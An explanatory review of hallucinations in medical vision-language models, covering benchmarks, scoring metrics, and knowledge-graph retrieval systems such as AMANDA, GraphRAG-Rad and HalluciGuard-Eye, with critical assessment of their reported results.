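# Reducing hallucination in medical vision-language models with knowledge-graph retrieval and preference tuning

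## Medical vision-language models and the errors they make

A medical vision-language model takes text and a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, a CT or MRI scan, or a photograph of stained tissue. It replies with text, which can range from a single word to a whole radiology report. Developers intend these models to draft reports and answer clinicians' questions, but the replies often contain false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. For example, a model may place a lesion on the wrong side of the body or recommend a drug that would harm the patient. Much of the work on reducing these errors involves either giving the model medical facts when it receives a question or training it further on pairs of better and worse answers.

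### How the models work

Most medical vision-language models have three parts. The image encoder is a neural network that divides the picture into small squares and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers summarising what the square shows. A connector, usually a very small network, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted vectors and the question and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this design from systems that only match images with texts and cannot write anything.

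If m is the image, q the question and y₁, y₂, y₃ the successive tokens of the answer, the model gives the whole answer the probability

p(y | m, q) = p(y₁ | m, q) × p(y₂ | m, q, y₁) × p(y₃ | m, q, y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor depends on both the image and the preceding words, and the formula does not separate their influences. If "left" follows a certain phrase more often than "right" does in the training reports, the model may give "left" a higher probability even when the image shows the right lung.

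LLaVA-Med, from Microsoft, is the older of two research models that recur in the literature on medical hallucination. Li, Wong and colleagues (2023) started from a general-purpose model with a seven-billion-parameter language model and trained it in two stages. In the first stage, the model learned to reproduce the captions of 600,000 images from biomedical papers, and training changed only the connector between the image encoder and the language model. In the second, it learned from conversations about some 60,000 images, and training changed both the connector and the language model. The image encoder stayed fixed, so neither stage could teach it to detect details it had previously missed. The two stages took less than 15 hours in total on eight graphics processors.

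OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote those conversations from the captions and surrounding text, without access to the images. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2024) considered this a serious weakness in *HuatuoGPT-Vision, Towards Injecting Medical Visual Knowledge into Multimodal LLMs at Scale*, and they show a text-only model mistaking a figure with three brain scans for a single scan. They gave GPT-4V, a version that accepts images, each image with its text to produce 1.3 million training items. A base model's average score on four question-answering benchmarks rose from 51.0 per cent to 55.6 with LLaVA-Med's data and to 62.7 with the new data. The new dataset was also more than twice as large, so this comparison alone does not show how much of the gain came from quality.

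The image encoder in those experiments accepts images of 336 by 336 pixels. A digital chest X-ray often measures more than 2,000 pixels a side, so shrinking it to fit may erase a faint finding before the image information reaches the language model.

The full HuatuoGPT-Vision has 34 billion parameters, but experimenters often prefer smaller models. In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a version built on a seven-billion-parameter language model, along with LLaVA-Med 1.5. Both models got their medical training through supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model to reproduce reference answers. This makes the right answer more probable but does not target any particular wrong answer to make it less probable.

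### Visual errors and knowledge errors

A hallucination is a statement in the output that the image or established medical knowledge contradicts or does not support. Errors about the image and errors about medical knowledge are different failures, as an invented case shows.

A woman with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, comes to hospital with a fever and a cough. Her chest X-ray shows an opacity, a pale patch where healthy lung looks dark, in the lower lobe of the right lung. Her doctor gives a medical vision-language model the image, mentions the myasthenia, and asks what the X-ray shows and which antibiotic would suit her. The model replies that there is an opacity in the left lower lobe, probably pneumonia, and that levofloxacin is suitable for someone with myasthenia gravis.

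The wrong lobe is a visual error, a hallucination that comes from misreading the image. It is an easy mistake to make because the patient's right side normally appears on the left of a chest X-ray. The drug advice is a knowledge error, because it would be false even if the model had read the image correctly. Levofloxacin can worsen muscle weakness in people with myasthenia gravis, and its US label carries a warning to avoid it in these patients. The two errors are largely unrelated, so even a complete drug database would not help the model identify which side of this woman's chest is pale.

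*MedHEval* (Chang, Kass-Hout and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction and gives a real example of a knowledge error, in which a model correctly described consolidated lung tissue but offered asthma and pleural effusion as its causes, where the reference answer was pulmonary oedema or lung cancer. It also adds a third type, "context misalignment", for answers that ignore the patient's history. In the levofloxacin example, if the model had named the drug without mentioning the myasthenia, it would be hard to tell whether it lacked the relevant fact or failed to apply it. Either way, the answer would contradict medical knowledge and so count as a knowledge error under the definition above, but the cause matters for the remedy because a model that disregards part of its prompt may also disregard a retrieved fact.

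*MedHallTune* (2025) divides visual errors into things that are not in the image and wrong attributes of things that are. The misplaced opacity is an error of the second kind. Kim and colleagues sorted the mistakes they found into four groups: naming the wrong kind of image, confusing sides or positions, naming the wrong body part, and being too vague about the location, as when a model writes "right lung" for "right lower lobe". The last group fits the definition of hallucination badly, because "right lung" is true but lacks detail.

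An omission can be as dangerous as an invented finding. If the model had described the woman's heart and ribs correctly but left out the opacity, every statement in its report would be true, and she might go home untreated. Expressing uncertainty is justified when the image is ambiguous. For example, "An opacity in the right lower lobe, which may be pneumonia or a partly collapsed lobe" is a good answer if the image leaves both possibilities open. But hedged wording does not make a statement justified. Li and colleagues give an example in which LLaVA-Med was asked about implanted devices in an X-ray whose caption mentions only one, a breathing tube. It replied that there were several, and that these "may include" breathing tubes, central venous catheters and pulmonary artery catheters. Here "may" introduces a list of plausible devices rather than expressing doubt about something visible in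 the image.

### The two main tasks

In visual question answering, the model answers a question about an image. A closed question, such as "Is there an opacity in the right lower lobe?", offers a fixed choice of answers, usually yes or no. An open question, such as "Where is the opacity?", asks for a phrase, and the reference answer might be "right lower lobe". The three main datasets are VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA. VQA-RAD has 3,515 questions, written by clinicians, about 315 radiology images of the head, chest and abdomen. SLAKE has 642 radiology images with questions in English and Chinese, and it includes a small knowledge graph for the questions that need outside medical facts. PathVQA has 32,799 questions about 4,998 microscope and other pathology images.

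Scores on these datasets depend heavily on whether the model has trained on them. On the closed questions of VQA-RAD, Li and colleagues measured 61 per cent for one version of LLaVA-Med that had never trained on the dataset, and 84 per cent after fine-tuning on its training questions. Random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, so the lower score is only modestly better than chance.

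In report generation, the model receives a chest X-ray and an instruction to describe the findings, and the reference is the report a radiologist wrote at the time. The largest commonly used source is MIMIC-CXR, with about 377,000 X-rays; IU-Xray, from Indiana University, has a few thousand reports. Real reports are imperfect references because they compare the image with earlier scans or cite the patient's history, neither of which the model is given. A model trained to imitate them learns to write "unchanged since the previous examination" even when it has received only one examination. Kim and colleagues removed such phrases before testing.

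Researchers also turn reports into questions to test models. In *Reducing Hallucinations of Medical Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used software to extract disease names from each report and a language model to determine from the report whether the patient had each disease. For a report of an examination that ruled out stenosis, the question is "Does the patient have stenosis?" and the correct answer is "no". The tested model must answer from the image alone.

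### How researchers score the answers

The measure for closed questions is accuracy, the share answered correctly. Open questions are harder to score. Li and colleagues used recall, the share of words in the reference answer that appear in the model's answer. If the reference answer is "right lower lobe", then "left lower lobe" scores two thirds and "either the right or the left lower lobe" gets a full score.

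Several measures exist for reports. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o break each reference report into single statements and judge whether the model's text entails each one, partly entails it, contradicts it or leaves it open. With N reference statements,

completeness = (entailed + ½ × partly entailed) / N

contradiction = contradicted / N

Suppose the radiologist's report on the woman's X-ray contains four statements: there is an opacity, it is in the right lower lobe, the heart is of normal size, and there is no fluid around the lungs. If a model reports only a left-sided opacity, its output entails the first statement and contradicts the second, so its entailment and contradiction scores are both 25 per cent. If the model also invented a broken rib, neither score would change, because none of the four statements concerns the ribs. The contradiction score therefore measures hallucinations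 that contradict the reference report, but not invented findings on subjects the report doesn't mention.

CHAIR starts from the generated report and measures the share of its findings that do not appear in the real one, so the invented rib would raise the score. Chang and colleagues extracted the findings with CheXbert, a program that sorts them into 14 categories such as lung opacity and fracture. None of the categories records a side, so the wrong lobe in the example would not raise the score.

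RadGraph-F1 converts both reports into small graphs of observations and body parts, then combines precision (how much of the generated graph is right) with recall (how much of the reference graph it covers). It does register the side, but cheaply. "Opacity", "lower" and "lobe" all match, and only "right" against "left" does not. GREEN gives the error more weight. A language model trained for the purpose lists the findings that agree and the clinically significant errors, which include false findings, missed findings and wrong locations, and the score is

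GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

GREEN counts omitted and invented findings in the same denominator, so a better score may mean fewer hallucinations or only fewer omissions. None of these report measures would detect the advice about levofloxacin, because a radiologist's report contains no prescriptions to compare it with. Evaluations detect knowledge errors only when someone has written questions that test for them.

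For such questions, researchers often use another language model as the grader. Chang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the reference answer and had it rate each response from 0 (no hallucination) to 5. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with those of two human annotators, which is good enough for comparing models, but errors in the reference answer can make its ratings wrong. This is a particular risk for questions about opacities, because radiologists disagree about them.

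Evaluation practices vary between studies. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) set up ReXrank, a public leaderboard for chest X-ray reports, because the field had no standard benchmark. Mehmood and colleagues sampled 13 well-known studies, including some of image matching and question answering. They found that four included any evaluation by human experts and none reported RadGraph-F1.

### Scoring better by saying less

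A hallucination rate such as CHAIR is the share of a model's statements that are hallucinated, so a model can lower it by making fewer statements. If a real report contains four findings, a model that lists five, three of them correct, has a CHAIR of 40 per cent and recovers 75 per cent of the real findings. A model that lists a single correct finding has a CHAIR of zero but misses three of the four.

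Real models can also hallucinate less while missing more findings. On the MIMIC-CXR reports in *MedHEval*, the medical model RadFM had a CHAIR of 6.9 per cent against 12.0 for GPT-4o, but it recovered only 25 per cent of the key findings, against 34 for GPT-4o. On the yes-or-no questions of Chu and colleagues, RadFM made few false claims of disease because it seldom answered "yes". Of its "yes" answers, 92 per cent were correct, but it found only 21 per cent of the diseases present. Mitigation methods can have the same effect. The decoding method M3ID cut LLaVA-Med 1.5's CHAIR from 19.7 to 18.2 per cent, but it also cut recall from 13.3 to 10.7 per cent.

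Omissions can also lower the contradiction score, because a model cannot contradict a reference statement about something it never mentions. A hallucination rate is therefore almost impossible to interpret without a measure of coverage. In Kim and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-Med contradicted 12 per cent of reference statements in X-ray reports and HuatuoGPT-Vision 23 per cent, but LLaVA-Med's completeness was also lower, at 16 per cent against 22, so its lower contradiction score may not mean it is safer.

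### How common the errors are

Hallucinations are very common in the research models. Chang and colleagues asked a range of models closed questions about visible features. LLaVA-Med 1.5 answered 68 per cent correctly on chest X-rays and 50 per cent on a mixture of X-rays, CT and MRI, compared with 79 and 74 per cent for GPT-4o. About a fifth of the findings in LLaVA-Med 1.5's written reports were absent from the radiologist's, and that figure excludes errors about which side of the body a finding was on. CheXagent, a model specialised in chest X-rays, had a rate of 7 per cent and recovered slightly more findings than GPT-4o. But skill at reading one kind of image evidently does not bring medical knowledge with it, since CheXagent did worst of the three on open questions of medical knowledge, with an average hallucination rating of 2.1 out of 5, compared with 1.8 for LLaVA-Med 1.5 and 0.8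 for GPT-4o.

A year later, Kim and colleagues measured average accuracy across VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA at 39 per cent for LLaVA-Med, 49 per cent for HuatuoGPT-Vision and 58 per cent for GPT-4.1. Their expert reviewers found severe misreadings in more than four fifths of the LLaVA-Med outputs they checked.

General-purpose models have improved quickly since then. For *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected 50 deliberately hard cases and asked for a single diagnosis for each. Board-certified radiologists scored 83 per cent, trainees 45 and the best model, GPT-5, only 30. Two months later, the same group's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (CRASH Lab, 2025) reported a score of 51 per cent for Google's next model. The margins of error are wide with only 50 cases, and the instructions forbade any expression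 of doubt, so every model had to guess when uncertain.

The second version of the test, in 2026, dropped that rule. It has 200 cases, and models may answer "I don't know" for zero points, while a confident wrong answer loses as many points as a confident right one earns. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 989 of 2,000 possible points and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest plain accuracy among the models, close to that of the radiologists. Models answering when they should have declined contributed a lot to the remaining gap. This problem was worst among the open-weight and specialised medical models, which attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with some confidence.

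Other comparisons favour the large general models too. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports gains of roughly 10 to 40 percentage points over GPT-4o on several tasks that combine images with patient data. In *NeuroVLM-Bench* (2026), a test on brain imaging, medical training helped models identify the type of scan, but the medically trained models still trailed the best general-purpose models in diagnosis. Small medical models remain the usual subjects of research on hallucination because their weights and training data are public, so anyone can retrain them and compare the result with the original. However, testing a remedy on a seven-billion-parameter model such as LLaVA-Med cannot show how much it would help a much stronger model.

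Retrieval from a knowledge graph, a database of medical entities joined by named relations, would add the warning about levofloxacin and myasthenia gravis to the model's input before it answers. Preference tuning would instead change the model by training it on pairs of answers about the same X-ray, such as "right lower lobe" and "left lower lobe", until the first becomes more likely relative to the second.

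## The case for looking facts up in a knowledge graph

A trained model stores its medical knowledge in billions of numerical weights, and nobody can look through them to find what it has learned about levofloxacin. A knowledge graph stores facts outside the model as triples, such as (levofloxacin, avoid in, myasthenia gravis). A pharmacist can read this triple, compare it with the drug label and change it when the label changes. The model can then use the new version in its next answer without retraining.

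*Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a text-only system of this kind, built from Chinese diabetes guidelines. Each triple includes the identifiers of its source passages, so a clinician can trace a statement in an answer back to the guideline. When a guideline changes, only the affected triples need rechecking.

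Supporters also argue that triples preserve relations that text search tends to lose. Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation divides documents into passages and fetches those that most resemble the question. A passage on treating pneumonia may recommend levofloxacin, while the warning about myasthenia is in another document that hardly mentions pneumonia. In a graph, levofloxacin is a single entity linked to both conditions. *CuraView* (Ye, Kong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about hospital records, where a prescription, an allergy and a note about stopping a drug may be in three separate tables.

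But triples also lose information. Hu and colleagues give the example of asking which drugs people with hyperuricaemia (too much uric acid in the blood) should use with caution. The graph supplied two relevant triples, one about diuretics and one about a group of lipid-lowering drugs. Only a guideline passage added that drugs requiring caution in hyperuricaemia are contraindicated in gout, the joint disease that uric acid can cause. Their system therefore retrieves both passages and triples.

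### The steps from graph to answer

Several large graphs are public. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) merges more than 200 medical vocabularies, which helps software recognise "T2DM" and "type 2 diabetes mellitus" as the same disease. PrimeKG combines 20 sources into about 129,000 entities and 4 million relations, and covers 17,080 diseases. SPOKE draws on 41 databases and has 42 million entities and 160 million relations.

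Other teams extract a smaller graph from clinical guidelines. Hu and colleagues ran three language models over 1,905 guideline passages and obtained about 95,000 distinct triples. Expert review and synonym merging cut these to 15,636, and a later edition of the guideline raised the total to 34,672.

When a question arrives, software links its words to entities in the graph. The diabetes system looks first for entity names that appear verbatim in the question, then for matching words, then for similar spellings. An image needs an extra step because it contains no names.

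The search follows relations outwards from the linked entities. One step from myasthenia gravis might reach levofloxacin, and one step from pneumonia might reach the bacteria that cause it and the antibiotics that treat it. A second step adds facts about those bacteria and antibiotics. The number of triples grows quickly, so the software ranks them by relevance and keeps a few (15 in the diabetes system). It usually rewrites them as plain sentences and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes its answer, and some systems compare each claim in it with the graph.

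These steps suit the drug question about the woman with myasthenia gravis well. Her doctor mentioned the myasthenia in words, so linking is easy, and a single relation leads to the warning. If the graph contains that triple and the model uses it, the answer should no longer include the advice to use levofloxacin. But linking has to find both diseases, because a search that started only from pneumonia could return (pneumonia, treated by, levofloxacin), which is true but supports the dangerous advice.

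The misplaced opacity is much harder to fix, because the search starts from the wrong lobe. It might return that the left lower lobe is part of the left lung and that pneumonia can cause an opacity. Both statements are true, but neither contradicts the draft, because pneumonia can occur on either side. If the model made a worse error and mistook the opacity for fluid around the lung, the search would start from pleural effusion. It might then return heart failure and diuretics and miss the triples about pneumonia.

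### Two routes from an image to the graph

The simplest way to search a graph with an image is to have a model describe the image, then search for the words. *AMANDA* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) does this without training any model on the task. LLaVA-Med 1.5 writes a description and a first answer. GPT-4o revises the answer and rates its confidence in it from 1 to 5. If the score is too low, GPT-4o writes up to three follow-up questions, moving from the general appearance to particular structures, and LLaVA-Med answers them from the image. GPT-4o also picks out medical terms from all the text so far and looks them up in the SPOKE knowledge graph, and a filter keeps the facts most similar to the context. The cycle can run up to three times.

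AMANDA raised LLaVA-Med's average over nine scores from seven datasets from 42.1 to 61.5 per cent. Very little of that gain came from the graph. When Wang and colleagues removed graph retrieval, scores on VQA-RAD and SLAKE fell by 0.7 to 1.5 points, not much more than the standard deviation between repeated runs (0.5 to 0.9 points). Removing the follow-up questions lowered scores by 3.4 to 5.8 points, and removing the model that first reads the image lowered them by 19 to 35. IdealGPT, a general-purpose system that also asks follow-up questions but has no medical graph, averaged 60.2. On ProbMed, a set of yes-or-no questions designed to expose hallucinations, AMANDA raised LLaVA-Med's score from 31 to 78 per cent, but the ablation did not include ProbMed.

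A published example suggests why the graph mattered so little. When asked whether the mediastinum, the central part of the chest, had shifted, LLaVA-Med wrongly answered that it had moved to the right. Asked again in more detail, it described the heart and windpipe as central. The triple from SPOKE was only that lung disease can occur in the chest cavity, diaphragm and mediastinum. Wang and colleagues credit both this description and the triple for the corrected answer, but the triple gives no information about whether this patient's mediastinum had moved.

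A shared embedding does away with the description. Safari, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GraphRAG-Rad*, trained an image encoder to place chest CT images in the same vector space as the names of PrimeKG's entities. During training, software extracts medical terms from the radiologist's report, finds the matching entities and represents them by a single target vector e. The encoder turns the image into a vector q, and training reduces

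loss = 1 − cos(q, e)

which pulls an image of COVID-19 pneumonia towards entities such as "ground-glass opacity" and "viral pneumonia". For a new image with no report, the system takes the 20 entities nearest to q and every PrimeKG relation between them. Another module traces a path through this subgraph, for example from ground-glass opacity to viral pneumonia to COVID-19. A language model then writes the report from a weighted mixture of the image features and the result of that path.

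GraphRAG-Rad scored 0.625 on BLEU-4, which measures how much the generated report overlaps with the real one in word sequences up to four words long. It scored 0.535 with no graph and 0.512 with a randomly chosen subgraph, so irrelevant triples were slightly worse than none, and choosing relevant ones improved the wording. These scores are weak evidence about hallucination, because swapping "left" for "right" may barely change them. The test set had only 109 images, from a collection built around COVID-19, and Safari and colleagues did not measure how often the search found the right entities.

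The weighting between image and graph is described as a check on hallucination. In one case, the image features pointed to "normal" because of poor contrast, the graph path pointed to infection, and the system gave the path three quarters of the weight. But the path begins with features of the same image, and those features determine which part of the graph the system retrieves, so a confident path is not an independent reading of the scan.

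These experiments used different tasks and measures, so their results do not establish which route is better. A doctor can read and correct a written description before the search, but the description omits whatever the model failed to mention. A shared embedding avoids this problem, but it requires training on images with reports, and nobody can read the query it produces. With either route, a finding that the image encoder missed cannot guide the search.

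### HalluciGuard-Eye

*HalluciGuard-eye* (Wu, Ai and Wu, October 2026) applied the whole sequence to eye images. It focused on diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. It also included tests on optical coherence tomography (OCT) images, which show the retina in cross-section. The system uses the general-purpose LLaVA-1.5 design with a 13-billion-parameter language model.

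Its graph has 47,832 entities and 156,294 triples from ophthalmology guidelines, disease classifications, grading scales and published papers. The 23 relation types include "treated by" and "contraindicated for". A method called TransE gives every entity and relation a vector of 256 numbers, so that head plus relation lands near tail: the vector for a disease plus the vector for "treated by" should come close to the vector for a treatment. For each true triple (h, r, t), training also creates a false one (h′, r, t′) by swapping in a random entity, and it reduces

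max(0, 1 + d(h + r, t) − d(h′ + r, t′))

where d is distance. The loss reaches zero once the true triple fits better than the false one by a margin of 1.

The system retrieves evidence by averaging the vectors of the entities named in a candidate answer into a query, giving more weight to sight-threatening lesions. It fetches every triple whose head or tail has a cosine similarity above 0.75 with the query, then follows up to two further relations and keeps triples that score above 0.6. Changing these thresholds had little effect, with the share of responses containing a hallucination staying between 22.2 and 23.7 per cent across 15 combinations. The extra weight on sight-threatening lesions had a larger effect. Compared with a plain average, it raised the share of critical evidence among the top 20 results from 78.1 to 87.6 per cent and lowered the hallucination rate from 24.9 to 22.2 per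 cent.

Searching further through the graph has diminishing returns. The system found 72.4 per cent of the critical evidence with no expansion, 87.6 per cent with two steps and 89.8 per cent with four. But the hallucination rate was lowest at two steps and rose to 23.6 per cent at four, as the search brought in more irrelevant paths.

The system writes five candidate answers and scores each answer R, for image I and question Q, as

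score(R) = log p(R | I, Q) + 0.3 × alignment + 0.4 × grounding

Alignment estimates how well the answer matches the image, and grounding averages how closely each claim resembles its best piece of evidence from the graph. If both lie between 0 and 1, they can add at most 0.7 to the total. They can therefore change which answer ranks first only when the answer the model rates most probable is less than about twice as probable as the alternative. A claim can also resemble its evidence and still be false. A sentence recommending levofloxacin in myasthenia gravis may have a similar vector to the warning against it, because both name the same drug and disease.

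HalluciGuard-Eye's headline result is a 42.2 per cent reduction in hallucinations compared with what the abstract calls state-of-the-art medical models. That figure compares its hallucination rate of 22.2 per cent on EyePACS, a large set of retinal photographs, with 38.4 per cent for LLaVA-Med, the highest rate among the eight systems compared. The strongest competitor, MedRAG, which also retrieves from a knowledge graph, had a rate of 25.6 per cent, only 3.4 points higher than HalluciGuard-Eye's. HalluciGuard-Eye had also trained on eye images, whereas its competitors were not fine-tuned on these datasets.

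| System or change, on EyePACS | Responses with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 38.4 |
| MedRAG | 25.6 |
| HalluciGuard-Eye, complete | 22.2 |
| without the image-alignment module | 26.6 |
| without the module that ties claims to evidence | 28.1 |
| without the graph | 29.8 |
| with 10% of critical relations hidden | 22.8 |
| with 25% hidden | 24.6 |
| with 50% hidden | 28.9 |
| with all relations of rare or new entities hidden | 32.1 |

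By these figures, the graph accounts for 7.6 points of the 16.2-point advantage over LLaVA-Med. The last row is the most worrying, because hiding the graph's information on rare and new entities produced a higher rate than removing the graph altogether. The two figures come from separate experiments, but if the effect is real, an incomplete graph can be worse than none, and gaps are most likely in the cases where clinicians most need help.

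### How far to trust the headline figure

Wu and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated when its visual alignment score is below 0.50 and no supporting path in the graph has a grounding score of at least 0.60. HalluciGuard-Eye selects its answers by the same kinds of score. The measure is therefore partly circular, because picking the best-scoring of five answers will lower the measured hallucination rate even if the chosen answer is no truer than the others. The competing systems did not select answers this way. No ablation removes the selection step alone, so the size of the effect is unknown. The graph ablation has the same problem, since a system without a graph cannot favour answers that the graph supports.

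The rule is also lenient, because either kind of support is enough. For the woman's X-ray, it might pass the claim that an opacity in the left lower lobe suggests pneumonia even if the image shows no opacity there, because a graph can support the link between opacity and pneumonia.

The paper's second measure, the Hierarchical Factuality Score, combines scores for anatomy (weight 0.25), lesions (0.40) and recommendations (0.35). HalluciGuard-Eye scored 81.7 and MedRAG 76.2, but HalluciGuard-Eye was trained directly to optimise this score. A recommendation passes if a path of at most three relations in the graph supports the link between the diagnosis and the treatment. A similar check could pass levofloxacin for the woman's pneumonia, because it starts from the diagnosis in the image and not from her other illnesses.

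Comparisons with human labels avoid the circularity. On 1,500 reports with expert annotations, HalluciGuard-Eye located 89.2 per cent of lesions correctly, compared with 81.0 for MedRAG and 69.8 for LLaVA-Med. It graded severity correctly in 86.7 per cent of cases, compared with 78.2 for MedRAG. These are substantial gains on what would count as visual errors, but they do not show that the graph was responsible. The image-alignment module raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 14.9 points for the smallest lesions, and training on eye images presumably helped too. Retinopathy grading provides some evidence that the graph helps, since removing it lowered the area under the curve (the chance that the system ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one) from 0.951 to 0.917.

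Five ophthalmologists also reviewed 200 responses from each of four systems. On a five-point scale, they rated HalluciGuard-Eye 4.26 for accuracy and 3.92 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.72 and 3.28 for MedRAG and 2.84 and 2.42 for LLaVA-Med. These ratings support the ranking of the systems without relying on the graph's scores. The reviewers also judged whether each response made unsupported claims, but the paper reports only how well they agreed (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement), not the hallucination rate they found. The review therefore cannot confirm the 42.2 per cent figure.

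The system still performed fairly well on new data. On Messidor-2, a set of photographs from a different source that it had not trained on, its hallucination rate was 24.6 per cent, against 28.2 for MedRAG. Matching the photographs' quality and resolution to those of EyePACS reduced the system's rate to 23.7 per cent. Wu and colleagues also tested 928 eyes of 512 patients from one hospital. The system detected 88.9 per cent of the eyes with retinopathy that needed referral and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of the others, compared with 85.0 and 88.1 for MedRAG. On low-quality images its detection rate fell to 84.1 per cent.

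In the same patients, 8.5 per cent of responses (about one in twelve) contained a serious hallucination, defined as an unsupported statement that could plausibly delay a referral or prompt needless urgent treatment. The figure for MedRAG was 14.4 per cent. This measure is closer to what matters to patients than the headline one, but the paper does not say who judged the responses.

In the most practical test, 24 ophthalmologists made referral decisions on 480 cases with and without the system. With it, they caught 92.7 per cent of the cases needing referral, up from 86.9, and correctly cleared 91.0 per cent of the rest, up from 88.2. Serious errors fell from 11.5 to 6.9 per cent, and the median reading time fell from 52 seconds to 42. The system seems useful, at least on written-up cases. However, the doctors did not try a version without the graph, which might have helped them nearly as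 much.

Looking facts up in the graph is fast enough to be practical. Generating a report took 1.28 seconds on a data-centre processor and 2.47 seconds on a high-end consumer graphics card, of which the lookup took only 0.12 to 0.15 seconds. Retrieval also requires other work, including building and maintaining the graph.

### Checking a finished draft

Retrieval can also happen after the model has written its answer. CuraView checks hospital discharge summaries, which are text only, against a separate graph for each patient. A language model builds the graph from the patient's diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and other records. For each sentence in the summary, the software finds the 20 most relevant entities and their immediate neighbours in the graph. A second language model then grades the sentence from E1 (strong support) to E4 (direct contradiction).

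Ye and colleagues tested this on 1,103 sentences about 50 patients, using a language model to insert errors such as changing aspirin 81 mg to 325 mg. Their fine-tuned checker found 90.9 per cent of the contradictions, and 76.5 per cent of the sentences it flagged were real contradictions, for an F1 of 0.831. Two methods without a graph scored 0.639 and 0.631.

That comparison favors the graph, because the other methods used a checker without fine-tuning and had to find unsupported statements as well as contradictions. When CuraView used the same untuned checker and had to find both types of error, it scored 0.658, barely above the 0.639 of the method that searched plain text. This is the closest these experiments come to comparing triples with passages, and it gives little support to the claim that triples preserve relations better.

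The quality of the graph made more difference. With standard instructions, the language model turned one patient's records into 240 entities in seven disconnected pieces, with three entities for the patient. With better instructions, it produced 58 entities in a single connected graph. In the paper's ablation, this change raised detection F1 from 0.553 to 0.791.

A graph of the patient's records could reveal the error in a draft that says the woman has no history of myasthenia gravis. It could not by itself show that levofloxacin is unsafe for her, because CuraView's graph contains no general rules about contraindications. Missing evidence also does not prove an error. In one case, the checker flagged a true statement about intravenous fluids because the procedure records did not list them.

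Inserted errors may also be a poor guide to real ones. When Ye and colleagues ran the checker on summaries by Meditron-7B, a medical language model, it flagged 45 of 154 sentences and classed 38 of those as invented facts. But invented facts were the error type it identified worst in the main test, with an F1 of 0.11. No doctor reviewed the 45 flags, so the true error rate is unknown.

### Wrong, missing and unused triples

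An error in a knowledge graph can make a false answer appear to have a source. In an audit of 3,000 triples from the HalluciGuard-Eye graph, 92.7 per cent had adequate support. If that share holds throughout the graph, about 11,000 of its 156,294 triples lack adequate support. Support was slightly lower, at 91.9 per cent, for the clinical relations, which include treatments and contraindications.

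Automatic extraction can be far less accurate. Hu and colleagues had experts label 1,888 triples that three language models had extracted from a new edition of the diabetes guideline, and 859 were wrong. The sample was stratified, so this is not the error rate of the whole set. Of these errors, 500 were facts that the source contradicted or did not support, 181 had the wrong entity or entity boundaries, 93 had an imprecise relation, such as "contraindicated for" instead of "use with caution", and 28 reversed the relation.

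The remaining 57 had lost a condition. For example, a guideline might advise against a drug in severe kidney disease, and the triple might omit "severe". Such errors are dangerous because the triple looks complete and its source does discuss the drug and the disease. A clinician who follows a link to the original passage can catch the mistake.

Their remedy is to give each triple a quality score and keep using it after the graph is finished:

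Q = 0.3 × structure + 0.7 × evidence

rank = 0.4 × Q + 0.6 × relevance

Structure measures whether the triple fits the graph's rules, such as whether "treated by" joins a disease to a treatment. Evidence reflects how many models extracted the triple, how many passages support it and whether a person has approved it. The prompt also sorts triples into three tiers, with an instruction to treat the lowest as unconfirmed. On the labelled triples, a randomly chosen correct triple had a higher Q than a randomly chosen wrong one about 75 per cent of the time. That makes Q useful for ranking but too weak to replace human review, especially since a false triple can have a valid structure.

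The full system omitted a required fact in 5.3 per cent of answers, compared with 16.3 per cent without retrieval, and contradicted the guideline or graph in 2.7 per cent, compared with 16.3. Ranking by quality explains a modest part of this improvement, cutting omissions from 8.3 to 5.0 per cent when added to a system that already retrieved triples and passages. Contradictions then fell from 4.7 to 2.7 per cent when tier labels were added, but this difference could be due to chance. Two clinicians who did not know which system had written each answer rated the full system 4.68 out of 5, against 4.21 without retrieval.

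These results come from favourable conditions. Hu and colleagues wrote the questions behind the omission and contradiction figures from facts already in the graph, so the necessary triple was always available, which may not be the case in ordinary use. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *MKG-RAG-BENCH*, found that answers on VQA-RAD and SLAKE were worse with retrieval from a graph built on hospital X-ray data than with no retrieval, and they blame both missing and irrelevant triples. A missing warning is particularly hard to notice. If a graph links levofloxacin to pneumonia but not to myasthenia gravis, the search returns the recommendation without the warning. The diabetes system's prompt instructs the model to report when the evidence is insufficient, but that helps only if the gap is apparent.

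A model may also receive the right triple and fail to use it, but this was rare in the diabetes experiment. Of the 16 answers that still omitted a required fact, 15 did so because the search had not returned the triple, and only one omitted a triple that was in the prompt. Better linking and ranking would therefore have helped far more than a model that used the triples in its prompt more reliably. But the experiment used a large text model and questions written to match the graph. A small vision-language model has to reconcile the triple with an image and with its own initial interpretation, and may do so less reliably.

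A system's design can also lead it to discount evidence. For closed questions, AMANDA's prompt tells GPT-4o to keep its first answer unless something strongly contradicts it. This prevents irrelevant triples from changing correct answers, but it also leaves some wrong answers in place when the triples are relevant. GraphRAG-Rad instead learns how much weight to give the graph, and when the graph lacked a rare abnormality, it gave the image 85 per cent of the weight. HeteroRAG addresses the problem by training the model itself on when to rely on retrieved material.

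## The case for training the model to prefer correct answers

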